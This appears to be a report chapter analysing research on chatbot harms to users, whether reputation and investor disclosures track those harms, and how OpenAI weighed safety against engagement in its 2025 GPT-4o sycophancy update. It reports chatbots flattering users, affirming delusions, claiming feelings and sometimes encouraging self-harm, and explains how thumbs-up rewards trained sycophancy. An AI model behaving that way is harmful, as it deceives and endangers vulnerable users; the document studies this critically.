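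When the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, participants who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. But the adjustment weakens this evidence for voice because it removes part of the voice's own effect: people talked to the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and typed for only 4.4. Voice's advantages also shrank among people who used it for longer.

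Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the experiment, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. Use was also light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day overall and under 28 for even the heaviest user. The results help in judging the effects of a month of moderate use, but are much less useful for judging the effects on people who spend whole evenings with a companion app.

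### People who report harm

At the opposite extreme, Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the researchers used a language model to label each one for 28 kinds of content. They checked 560 of these labels against their own judgments, and the two matched about 78% of the time.

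More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of all their messages, and claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and conversations continued about twice as long after romantic messages as after others. When users mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. The paper gives conflicting figures, 33% and 17%, for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts.

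The logs are strong evidence that chatbots sometimes join in a delusion instead of questioning it. They can't show how often this happens, because the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The researchers also had no logs from similar users who came to no harm, and chatbots may flatter those users just as much. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced as ChatGPT's default.

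*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, September 2026) analyzes 185 reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, collected through a form on its website. Affected people wrote 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded what each report described.

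Delusions appeared in 102 reports (55.1%), and in about half of those the chatbot had affirmed the beliefs. Social isolation appeared in 56.8% of all reports, a relationship breakdown in 33% and job loss in 16.8%. Four reports described a death by suicide. About a third of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, and the raters suspected a new illness in 44.9%.

Nobody verified these accounts, and the people who wrote them had come to the website to report harm. Morrin and colleagues say their findings are an early warning and don't show how common such harm is or what caused it. It was hard to judge from short descriptions even whether someone had delusions, and the paired raters initially disagreed on 29% of the reports. The Human Line Project also supplied some of the logs that Moore and colleagues used, so the two studies may include some of the same people and shouldn't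 count as fully independent evidence.

### Patients' medical records

Medical records, unlike the volunteer reports, provide a known total to compare the cases with. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a medical centre in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 people, or 0.013%, whose psychosis had apparently worsened through chatbot use. According to Neuroscience News, Danish researchers found apparent harm from chatbots in 38 of nearly 54,000 patients, or about 0.07%.

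The American figure is probably too low, because a case counted only if the patient mentioned a chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. Bergson and colleagues say that their estimate "converges" with OpenAI's, but any resemblance is a coincidence, because theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of ChatGPT users in a single week.

Their more useful finding is that 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. People at the start of an illness may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with them. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

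### What would show causation

Many of these findings fit more than one explanation. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, the researcher Sarma calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. A chatbot might push someone into psychosis, or someone who is becoming psychotic might stay up all night talking to a chatbot. Each might also make the other worse. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. He also had drug-induced mania, so the chatbot was one of several influences. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, concludes that the existing evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

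The most informative evidence would come from comparing users with similar people who don't use the product. Researchers can't easily keep people away from chatbots for years, but they could pay a random half of a group of heavy users to stop for a month. Economists did this with Facebook in 2018 and found that people who stayed off the site for four weeks felt slightly better. Researchers doing the same with chatbots would need to watch for distress among people who had suddenly lost a companion.

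If chatbots do cause harm, more use should usually cause more of it. Phang and colleagues found this pattern in their experiment, where the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most became more dependent and less sociable. But these people had chosen to use it more, so their heavy use may not have caused the changes. A better test would randomly vary how much people use chatbots, for instance by giving some consenting users a daily limit.

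Timing can rule out some explanations. If a man's relatives noticed his delusions in March and he first opened ChatGPT in May, ChatGPT didn't start them, though it could still have made them worse. Researchers would need dated chat logs and medical records, because people's memories of when an illness began are unreliable.

Changes in harm after a company alters its model could also help show the cause. Morrin and colleagues had dates for 86 of their reports, and most of the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, which fits the theory that flattery was to blame, but it withdrew the update within days. That same month, it also expanded ChatGPT's memory to cover earlier conversations. ChatGPT's audience was growing quickly too, and the support group's form opened in August 2025, when people would have remembered recent events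 best.

The Tennessee records have a similar weakness. Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared in the notes after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. But more than half of the study period falls after that date, and ChatGPT had several times as many users by the end of 2025 as at the start of 2024, so most of the cases would have come after GPT-4o's release even if it had been no more dangerous than its predecessor.

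A company could tell these explanations apart with a randomised trial, as the imaginary companion company did with its memory feature. If OpenAI gave a less flattering model to a random half of a large group of volunteers and kept the old model for the rest, press coverage and growth in the audience would affect both halves equally. Phang and colleagues argue that users should be able to opt in to experiments on their emotional well-being. Asking users to opt in would make such a trial slower to organise, but it would still be possible.

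In October 2025, OpenAI said that its models' undesirable responses in sensitive conversations had fallen by 65% to 80%, but it has not published results on what happened to users. Better responses should help them, but the company would need to track how users fare outside the chat to know how much.

### Evidence of benefit

Some people get better with a chatbot's help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. Their symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* reports preliminary evidence that Woebot and Wysa, two mental health chatbots, can help with depression and anxiety.

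These results don't automatically apply to ChatGPT or Replika, because a chatbot built for therapy follows a treatment plan and usually has narrower limits. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, since people on it get no treatment. But many people who confide in a general chatbot have no therapist, so their realistic alternative may also be no treatment.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article by psychiatric researchers about risks that develop over days or weeks, also describes many benefits of everyday chatbot use as real. These benefits are rarely recorded, because people helped by a chatbot have no reason to contact an incident database or go to court. Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis should subtract the harm chatbots prevent from the harm they do. For general chatbots, nobody has good figures for either amount.

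## Whether reputation and public trust track harm to users

People who expect reputation to protect users assume that the companies doing the most harm lose the most standing. If so, a company can tell roughly which faults to fix first by watching its press coverage and trust ratings. Critics reply that the public reacts to whatever is vivid, funny or easy to screenshot, so a company that follows the headlines will often fix the wrong things. Publicised failures, companies' warnings to investors, share prices and surveys each give some evidence on who is right.

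### Publicised failures

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of real failures of chatbots and similar products that could hurt the organisation deploying them. The researchers, who work at the AI testing company Giskard, reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and news sites, and kept 68. Each case needed credible evidence, such as a plausible screenshot or confirmation by a reliable news organisation, and most of the conversation had to be public.

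The most serious consequence recorded for each deployer was damage to reputation in 87% of cases, legal liability in just over 10%, and financial loss in only two cases. About a fifth of the cases of reputational damage were severe, and the deployer often took the chatbot offline.

The collection includes only publicised failures, which nearly always cost a company some reputation, so these figures don't show that reputation is usually what a company loses when its chatbot fails. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The requirement for a public conversation probably also favours short, quotable exchanges over months of private messages. "Severe" refers to the effect on the deployer's business, and one sign of it is negative coverage in major international media, so the rating partly measures publicity.

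In 69% of the collection's 68 cases, or about 47, the deployer made no known change afterward to how the product operated. Only about nine cases involved mainly legal or financial damage. Even if none of those nine led to a change, at least 38 or so of the roughly 59 deployers whose main loss was reputational made no known change either. Some may have made repairs quietly. But bad publicity, even when deserved, does little for later users if it doesn't lead to a repair.

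### DPD and Tessa

Two of the severe cases embarrassed their deployers similarly but affected users differently. In January 2024, a customer of the delivery company DPD asked its chatbot for help finding a missing parcel. It couldn't help, so he got it to swear and to write a poem about how useless DPD was. His screenshots spread around the world, and DPD switched off the AI part of the chatbot. The swearing hurt nobody, since the customer had asked for it, though he still didn't know where his parcel was.

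Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered to people worried about their eating. In 2023 an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder tried it and published its advice, which included losing one to two pounds a week by cutting 500 to 1,000 calories a day. That advice might be ordinary for some dieters but could be dangerous for someone with anorexia. The charity took Tessa down.

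Reputation protected users in Tessa's case, since a public complaint quickly led the charity to remove a risky product. But the charity was already in the news for closing its telephone helpline soon after the staff voted to unionise. The same advice from an obscure wellness app might have attracted no attention. The person who exposed Tessa's advice also knew enough about eating disorders to recognise the danger, which a user who was currently ill might not have done.

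Le Jeune and colleagues list both cases among those with severe consequences for the deployer. That is reasonable for a study of business risk, but a manager using the same scale to decide what to fix would give a rude poem the same urgency as diet advice to people with anorexia. Most of the other severe cases they name also involve offensive or embarrassing output, such as the car dealership's chatbot that offered a Chevrolet for a dollar.

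Their largest financial loss also involved no injured user. In February 2023 Google published a promotional video in which Bard, its chatbot at the time, made a factual error about a space telescope. The mistake contributed to a fall of about $100 billion in the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind OpenAI, a reasonable concern for shareholders but one that has little to do with safety.

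### The risks companies disclose to investors

Companies listed in the United States must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In theory, these should eventually include harm to the public, because lawsuits, fines and lost customers make that harm costly to the company. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors.

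The researchers started with 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. A language model sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, and it agreed closely with a human coder on samples of each. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after the event. They checked whether the company had disclosed the incident's type of risk beforehand, and whether it disclosed that type of risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident itself.

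For 950 of the 1,901 incidents, the company disclosed the relevant type of risk neither before nor after. It had disclosed the risk both times for 845, only afterwards for 99, and only beforehand for seven. The results varied greatly with the kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Incidents whose type of risk the company disclosed |
|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors, false information and security flaws | 67% |
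| Fraud, scams and manipulation | about 58% |
| Discrimination, toxic content, privacy, employment and unsafe use | about 36% to 45% for each type |
| Harm to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power | 2% |

In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk in the chatbot incident, both before and after it happened, but not the type of harm the news outlets suffered.

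Allmendinger and colleagues also examined whom companies described as the victim. Of the 951 incidents whose type of risk appeared in a filing, 525 had at least one relevant passage that mentioned harm to someone outside the company. For another 365, the passages mentioned only harm to the company, such as fines, lost revenue or damage to its reputation. Those 365 included 35 of the 38 incidents in the category that includes overreliance on AI and unsafe use, where many of the chatbot harms in the families' lawsuits would belong.

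As with Anthropic's prospectus, securities law requires this focus on the company's own losses, so the omissions aren't necessarily breaches. They also don't prove that the companies' reputations were unaffected. A company as large as Alphabet can get a week of terrible headlines without losing enough money to matter to its shareholders. The researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed harm cost the company nothing or had a cost it didn't report.

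The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in a filing fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, an improvement that defenders of reputation can cite. But companies seem to have added general warnings about AI at around the same time as each other, after ChatGPT came out, and seldom in response to their own failures. Of the 1,049 incidents whose type of risk a company hadn't disclosed in advance, only 9% led the company to disclose it afterwards. Companies reported fewer than 2% of all the incidents.

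The study leaves out companies that didn't file with the American regulator, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. It also leaves out harms that journalists missed, so companies' real record of disclosing harm may be worse.

### Share prices and customers

Economists use share prices to estimate how much a company's reputation has suffered. In an *event study*, they estimate how the share price would have moved without a piece of news, given the rest of the market, and attribute the difference to the news. If a share falls 5% on a day when shares in similar companies fall 1%, the news seems to have lowered the price by about 4%.

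The results for AI failures are still weak. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found an average loss of 21.04% after AI incidents at American financial companies. But they studied only five companies, so a single collapse can greatly increase the average loss.

Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes another problem, which is technical and affects attempts to measure how AI news changes a company's share price. When news about one company also lowers its competitors' shares, those competitors no longer show what would have happened without the news. Suppose a scandal lowers the shares of a chatbot's maker by 5% and those of its competitors by 3%. An event study that uses the competitors as its benchmark will find an effect of only 2%.

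A larger study, Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026), isn't specific to AI. It examined 44,859 news items about companies' environmental, social and governance failings. Investors reacted more strongly to severe incidents, as they would if reputation tracked harm. They also reacted more strongly when an influential news outlet carried the story and when the problem was likely to affect the company's finances. So the same injury can cost a company more or less depending on who reports it and whether the victims can make the company pay.

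Investors may also react to harm that hasn't happened yet. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) looked at share prices in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. It sorted American companies by their ESG scores, which rate how well a company manages environmental, social and governance risks, and left out technology companies to focus on those that use AI. Relative to what overall market movements would predict, shares in the lowest-scoring fifth fell by 2.9% on average, while the highest-scoring fifth rose by about 1%. The link between scores and share performance was stronger at companies more exposed to AI, and strongest for the scores on data privacy and security.

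This is some of the better evidence for the market's side of the argument, because it suggests that investors can penalise poor risk management before anybody is hurt. But an ESG score is a rough guide to how a company will treat its chatbot's users, and regulators already fine companies for data breaches. The penalty also didn't leave investors worse off for long. Among companies with high exposure to AI, a portfolio with long positions in low scorers and short positions in high scorers gained around 55% over 2023 and 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret that gain as a reward for bearing extra risk, but it might also mean that the early fears were exaggerated.

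There is little sign that concern about harm has driven customers away from OpenAI. ChatGPT's audience kept growing between October 2025 and February 2026, while lawsuits over suicides received heavy coverage. Growth might have been faster without the coverage, and some worried parents may have stopped their children from using ChatGPT. But any loss of trust was too small, or had too little effect on behaviour, to outweigh the product's appeal.

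### How surveys measure trust

Surveys about trust in AI often measure quite different attitudes. Three large ones published in 2025 show the range. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran two of them, and researchers at the University of Melbourne ran the other with the accounting firm KPMG:

| Survey | What it asked about | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | Confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 5,410 American adults | 59% had little or none |
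| Melbourne and KPMG, November 2024 to January 2025 | Willingness to trust AI systems | About 48,000 people in 47 countries | 46% were willing |
| Pew, June 2025 | Whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel more excited or more concerned | 5,023 American adults | 50% were more concerned, 10% more excited |

A person could be concerned about AI because of its effect on jobs, have no confidence in the companies that make it, and still trust a chatbot with a recipe. Pew's question about concern helps track the public mood, but it doesn't measure trust. None of these questions covers whether a product has hurt the respondent. All three surveys came before the Raine family's lawsuit and its aftermath, so they provide a baseline but don't describe opinion at the end of 2026.

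Pew's results over time give a rough test of whether concern follows harm. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, soon after ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention. It then stayed almost level for two years, while chatbot use grew several times over and reports of harm multiplied. People seem to have reacted more to the technology's arrival than to later evidence of its effects. But Pew's question covers every use of AI, so it could easily miss a change in attitudes to chatbots.

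People's stated trust can also differ from their behaviour. In the Melbourne survey, 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking it, although fewer than half of all respondents were willing to trust AI. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on chatbot apologies, found a similar mismatch on a smaller scale. The researchers asked people whether a given mistake would make them angry, whether they would stop using the chatbot, and whether they would trust its next answer. The answers about trust fitted so poorly with the other two that the researchers analysed them separately.

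For a company that wants to protect users, the most useful measurement would compare how much people rely on the product for a particular task with how well it performs that task. A general approval score can't show whether people trust the product too much. For medication questions, the company could ask users how likely they think an answer is to be correct, record how often they check it, and compare both with the true error rate.

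### When lower trust is the right response

Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that an AI system is trustworthy only for certain tasks and a certain user. A chatbot might deserve a programmer's trust for help with a spreadsheet formula but not a depressed teenager's trust for emotional support. If reports about suicidal users make parents more wary of companion apps while office workers' trust stays the same, average trust will fall even though people are judging better when to trust AI.

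Rising trust can be harmful even when the product hasn't changed. Imagine a chatbot that answers 1,000 questions about medicines and gets 50 of them wrong. Users who check an answer always catch the error, and those who don't check follow the advice. These numbers are invented:

| | Wrong answers | Answers users check | Wrong answers users follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| After a reassuring advertising campaign | 50 | 20% | 40 |
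| After the same campaign and a real improvement | 30 | 20% | 24 |

The campaign alone doubles the number of people who follow bad advice. In the last row, the company has removed two-fifths of the product's errors, and users are right to trust it more than before. But their trust has grown faster than the product has improved, so more people follow wrong answers than at the start, even though the company's satisfaction scores would probably be excellent.

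Too little trust also does harm. A man who has read that chatbots make things up may ignore a chatbot's correct advice to call an ambulance, and die as a result. So a company should help users tell which answers to rely on, rather than simply try to lower trust, for instance by covering every answer in warnings that people soon stop reading.

Clatterbuck and colleagues give a moral reason, as well as a commercial one, for caring whether users' trust is well placed. People whose trust isn't well placed are deluded, and a company has reason not to delude its users. On this view, a company that encourages unearned trust wrongs the user even if every answer happens to be right. The danger is greatest for products that gain trust through warmth, such as the companion apps in the Singapore test.

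### When one company's failure affects others

A careful company can lose trust because of a careless one. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether people blame AI systems in general for what one of them does. In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about a workplace assistant, described as either a chatbot or a human. The assistant either followed standard procedure or disrupted its colleagues' work by deliberately downloading malicious software so that it would have an excuse for falling behind. Participants then rated how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to act morally or immorally.

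Bad behaviour by one assistant lowered people's opinion of other assistants about as much when the assistants were humans as when they were chatbots. In a second experiment with 684 people, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked about "AIs" or "humans" in general. This time, only the AI's misconduct lowered opinions of its whole group. They suggest that people may see AIs as more alike than humans are.

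They also describe 13 earlier experiments by Longoni and colleagues, involving more than 3,000 people, about mistakes in government welfare programmes. An AI's mistake damaged people's opinion of other AIs more than a human official's mistake damaged their opinion of other officials.

These experiments described fictional AI systems and didn't mention companies. A reader who hears that a Character.AI chatbot harmed a teenager might blame every chatbot, or might decide to use Claude instead. Sabotage is also an unusual failure, since most harmful output involves no apparent plan to cause trouble. The financial evidence is too limited to settle this. In the study of five financial companies, the wider industry lost 0.13% over three days, a change small enough to be due to chance.

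The damage to competitors is sometimes fair. Invented references and excessive flattery have appeared in models from several developers, so someone who catches one chatbot inventing a source has good reason to check the next chatbot's sources too. It makes less sense to distrust every developer because one skipped a test or ignored a staff warning. News reports would help readers judge this if they explained whether a fault was common to language models or came from a decision at one company.

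### Apologies and repairs

Crisis communication researchers sort companies' public responses to a failure into three strategies, which Popchanovska and colleagues summarise. A company can deny the problem or blame somebody else, play it down with excuses, or try to rebuild trust with an apology and compensation. Its choice depends on how much the public holds it responsible. A company that cares only about its image may therefore apologise for an obvious fault and deny a serious one that is hard to trace.

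News reports are a poor record of the fixes companies make. Popchanovska and colleagues collected responses from 9,705 incident entries, each based on one news article. They note that engineering fixes and retraining usually stay private, while lawsuits, fines and public statements get reported. A company may also announce a measure and never carry it out. So the public can misjudge companies, trusting one that issued a good statement more than one that fixed its model privately.

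Ashktorab and colleagues studied apologies by chatbots rather than companies. They showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, and asked them to choose between two apologies at a time. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an explanatory one gave the cause of the mistake, and an empathic one acknowledged its effect on the user. People generally preferred explanatory apologies, but they favoured empathic ones when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem solving, and had no clear preference when it had invented an academic reference.

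The experiment shows which apology people like best, but not whether an apology restores trust. Every apology came with a successful correction, and the fictional user was always satisfied. To explain the invented reference, the chatbot said it had produced its answer from patterns in its training data without checking it. A user who understood that should expect the same mistake again and trust the chatbot less.

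Ashktorab and colleagues review earlier studies of robots and other automated agents, which suggest that people see an agent as more capable if it offers a plan to fix the error as well as an apology. In another of these studies, acknowledgement and explanation built more trust than compensation alone, though compensation produced more immediate satisfaction. This tempts companies to spend money on the wording of their apologies. But the philosopher Nick Smith, whose account the researchers use, holds that a full apology includes a commitment to reform, and only the company can keep a commitment its chatbot makes.

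Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that withdrawing a harmful product doesn't automatically restore trust. His main example is a Dutch government system that flagged childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. The system wasn't a language model, but the case shows how long repair can take. A parliamentary inquiry reported in 2020 that the authorities had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in January 2021, and reports that year indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Families who were still owed money could reasonably distrust the tax authority even after it switched off the algorithm.

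Public pressure sometimes changes a product. Allmendinger and colleagues mention that Snap added safeguards to its My AI chatbot and that the driverless car company Cruise recalled the software in its whole fleet after an accident, both under pressure from the press, regulators or courts. They also cite two studies in which publishing a measured failure seems to have led to improvement. Injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. AI companies narrowed the gaps in their products' error rates between groups of people after an independent audit named the companies and published the figures. In both cases, outsiders had a number they could check again later, so an apology or a better advertisement wouldn't have been enough.

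## How companies weigh safety against product goals

Outside pressure mostly comes after a product is on sale. Before that, people inside the company decide whether a suspected harm is a good enough reason to delay or cancel a release. They may *weigh* the release, estimating its benefits and harms and going ahead if the benefits are larger. Or they may apply *fixed limits* that the company set beforehand and that no benefit can override, such as a rule against releasing any model that could teach an amateur to make nerve gas. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits "side constraints" because they restrict how we may pursue our goals and are not themselves goals to trade off.

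### One launch decided both ways

Suppose a company with 50 million users wants to give its chatbot a warmer personality. Staff count the effects over a year in hours of a user's time. Slightly better conversations are worth one hour to a user. A severe crisis, such as a delusion that puts someone in hospital, costs 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. All these numbers are invented:

| Effect over a year | Users | Hours each | Total hours |
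|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better conversations | 30,000,000 | +1 | +30,000,000 |
| No noticeable change | 19,990,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Severe crisis | 10,000 | −1,000 | −10,000,000 |
| Everyone | 50,000,000 | +0.4 on average | +20,000,000 |

If the company weighs benefits against harms, it should release the update, since the average user gains 0.4 hours. But suppose it had already ruled that no update may cause a severe crisis in more than one user in 20,000. This update causes a severe crisis in one user in 5,000, so the company can't release it, even if everybody else would gain ten times as much.

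The people who decide whether to release a new version also can't see the harm in the average. Before a full release, companies often run an *A/B test*, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. If 100,000 people try the warmer chatbot, about 60,000 will like it slightly better and 20 will have a crisis. Average satisfaction will go up, and the number of users who come back each day may go up too, partly because some of those 20 are talking to the chatbot all night.

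The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known example against simply adding up small benefits. A technician at a television station is trapped under equipment that gives him painful electric shocks, and his colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon thought they should free him however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable. Defenders of weighing can reply that we accept such trades all the time, as when we build a road that saves thousands of drivers a few minutes each, though someone will eventually die on it. But each driver takes a small risk in return for a benefit, whereas the chatbot's risk falls mainly on people already prone to delusions, who may get little out of a warmer personality.

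Fixed limits also have problems. Someone has to choose a limit of one in 20,000 over one in 200,000, and they probably can't do that without weighing harm against benefit. A limit of zero would probably stop every release to 50 million people. A limit can also keep a worse product on sale. If the existing chatbot causes 15,000 crises a year, blocking an update that would cause 10,000 leaves more people hurt, so the limit should apply to the old version too.

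In this example the two methods give different answers partly because the company has only considered releasing the update now or never. Suppose six weeks of extra work would prevent 90% of the crises. The delay loses about 3.5 million hours of benefit, but the first year's total rises from 20 million hours to nearly 26 million, and the crisis rate falls to one in 50,000, which is within the limit. Careful weighing and strict adherence to the limit would then both lead the company to wait, though they would still give different answers if no repair were possible.

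### The GPT-4o update

In spring 2025, OpenAI set fixed limits for some dangers and weighed others against product goals. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a new model had to pass safety tests before release, mostly for direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for invented facts and deception, but used the results mainly to track progress. To judge personality, it relied on general tests, A/B tests and the opinions of experienced staff, who chatted with each model in what the company called "vibe checks".

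The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal for reinforcement learning, based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so this signal could reward sycophancy. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

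The invented numbers below show how that can happen without anyone wanting a flatterer. The last column assumes that the main signal counts for 40% of the total and the thumbs for 60%:

| Response | Main signal | Thumbs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism of a business plan | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Praise for the same plan | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

With the main signal alone, honest answers score much higher than praise. Once thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings count for more than about 57% of the total, praise scores higher, and training makes it more common.

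Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how OpenAI chose the final version. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt wrong because it tried too hard to prolong conversations and praised users excessively.

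OpenAI released it anyway, starting on 24 April. Users quickly complained about its flattery. One jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technology officials, cites a more worrying example, in which a user said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT told this user it was proud of them.

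By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. In an explanation published on 2 May, it described the release as "the wrong call". It promised to block launches over behaviour problems, including problems with invented facts, deception, reliability and personality, and to hold back a model based on staff's judgement even when the A/B tests looked good.

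### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and the newspaper agree that the company gave good numbers more weight than the testers' unease, but they differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, though some testers felt the model was "slightly" off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

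OpenAI would be more to blame if the testers had named the fault before it released HH than if they had only a vague feeling, just as a driver who knew the brakes were faulty is more to blame than one who never had them inspected. The reporters interviewed many employees, some anonymously and others with the company's approval, so their account is less likely to reflect a single point of view. OpenAI's account has the advantage of coming from people with all the records, but they wrote it within days of a public embarrassment.

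Even by its own account, OpenAI could easily have done better. Its published rules for the model already prohibited sycophancy, but its release process included no test for it, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's staff were also studying emotional reliance, but that research wasn't yet part of the release process. Managers could see how many more people came back each day, but they had no figure for how many were harmed because the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

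The emphasis on daily use was fairly new at OpenAI. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT and oversaw the update, said that tracking usage was controversial when the company began in early 2023, because researchers wondered why usage mattered. By April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company aims for "healthy engagement" and looks at return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

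Georgetown Law's brief also cites earlier cuts to OpenAI's safety work. The company dissolved its "superalignment" team in May 2024, and in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing. These cuts may reflect the company's priorities, but they don't explain the HH decision very well. The superalignment team worked on controlling future systems far more capable than people, not on ChatGPT's tone, and the staff who did work on tone noticed that something was wrong.

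### From the rollback to "Code Orange"

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that it described as having "more balanced responses". But Altman had just written that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the gains in maths, science and coding over the previous version.

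This second decision deserves more attention than the first because OpenAI could no longer say that its tests had missed the problem. Altman and other leaders had also received strange emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no one else ever had. OpenAI may have judged GG's flattery mild enough to tolerate for a while. But it promised to let personality problems block future launches while its default model had a personality fault that its chief executive had publicly acknowledged. If OpenAI had applied the new rule to models already on sale, it would have had to choose between the rule and the coding gains.

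GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend.

In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo of goals, which included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman had recently said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

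In December, Altman raised the alarm at OpenAI to "code red". The company uses yellow, orange and red to show how urgently a product needs improvement (Quartz). He wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable, more personalised and able to answer a wider range of questions. To focus on this, OpenAI would delay other projects, including its advertising plans (Fortune, 2025).

Wanting 5% more daily users isn't wrong in itself, since a faster or more accurate chatbot would attract people without hurting anyone. Putting off advertising also removed one reason to keep users talking. But the number of daily users rises just as much when a lonely man starts confiding in ChatGPT every night as when an accountant starts using it for spreadsheets. Personalisation can also harm users as well as help them. OpenAI had found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no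 evidence that this happened broadly. A growth target is much safer if the same managers also have to keep users' dependence below a set limit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report the memo's other goals, so it may have included such a limit.

### OpenAI's practice since

Writers at Georgetown Law couldn't tell in July 2025 whether OpenAI had kept its promises, because the company had published only summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for outsiders to check them. They also asked who had been accountable for authorising the April release, which neither OpenAI's account nor the newspaper's makes clear.

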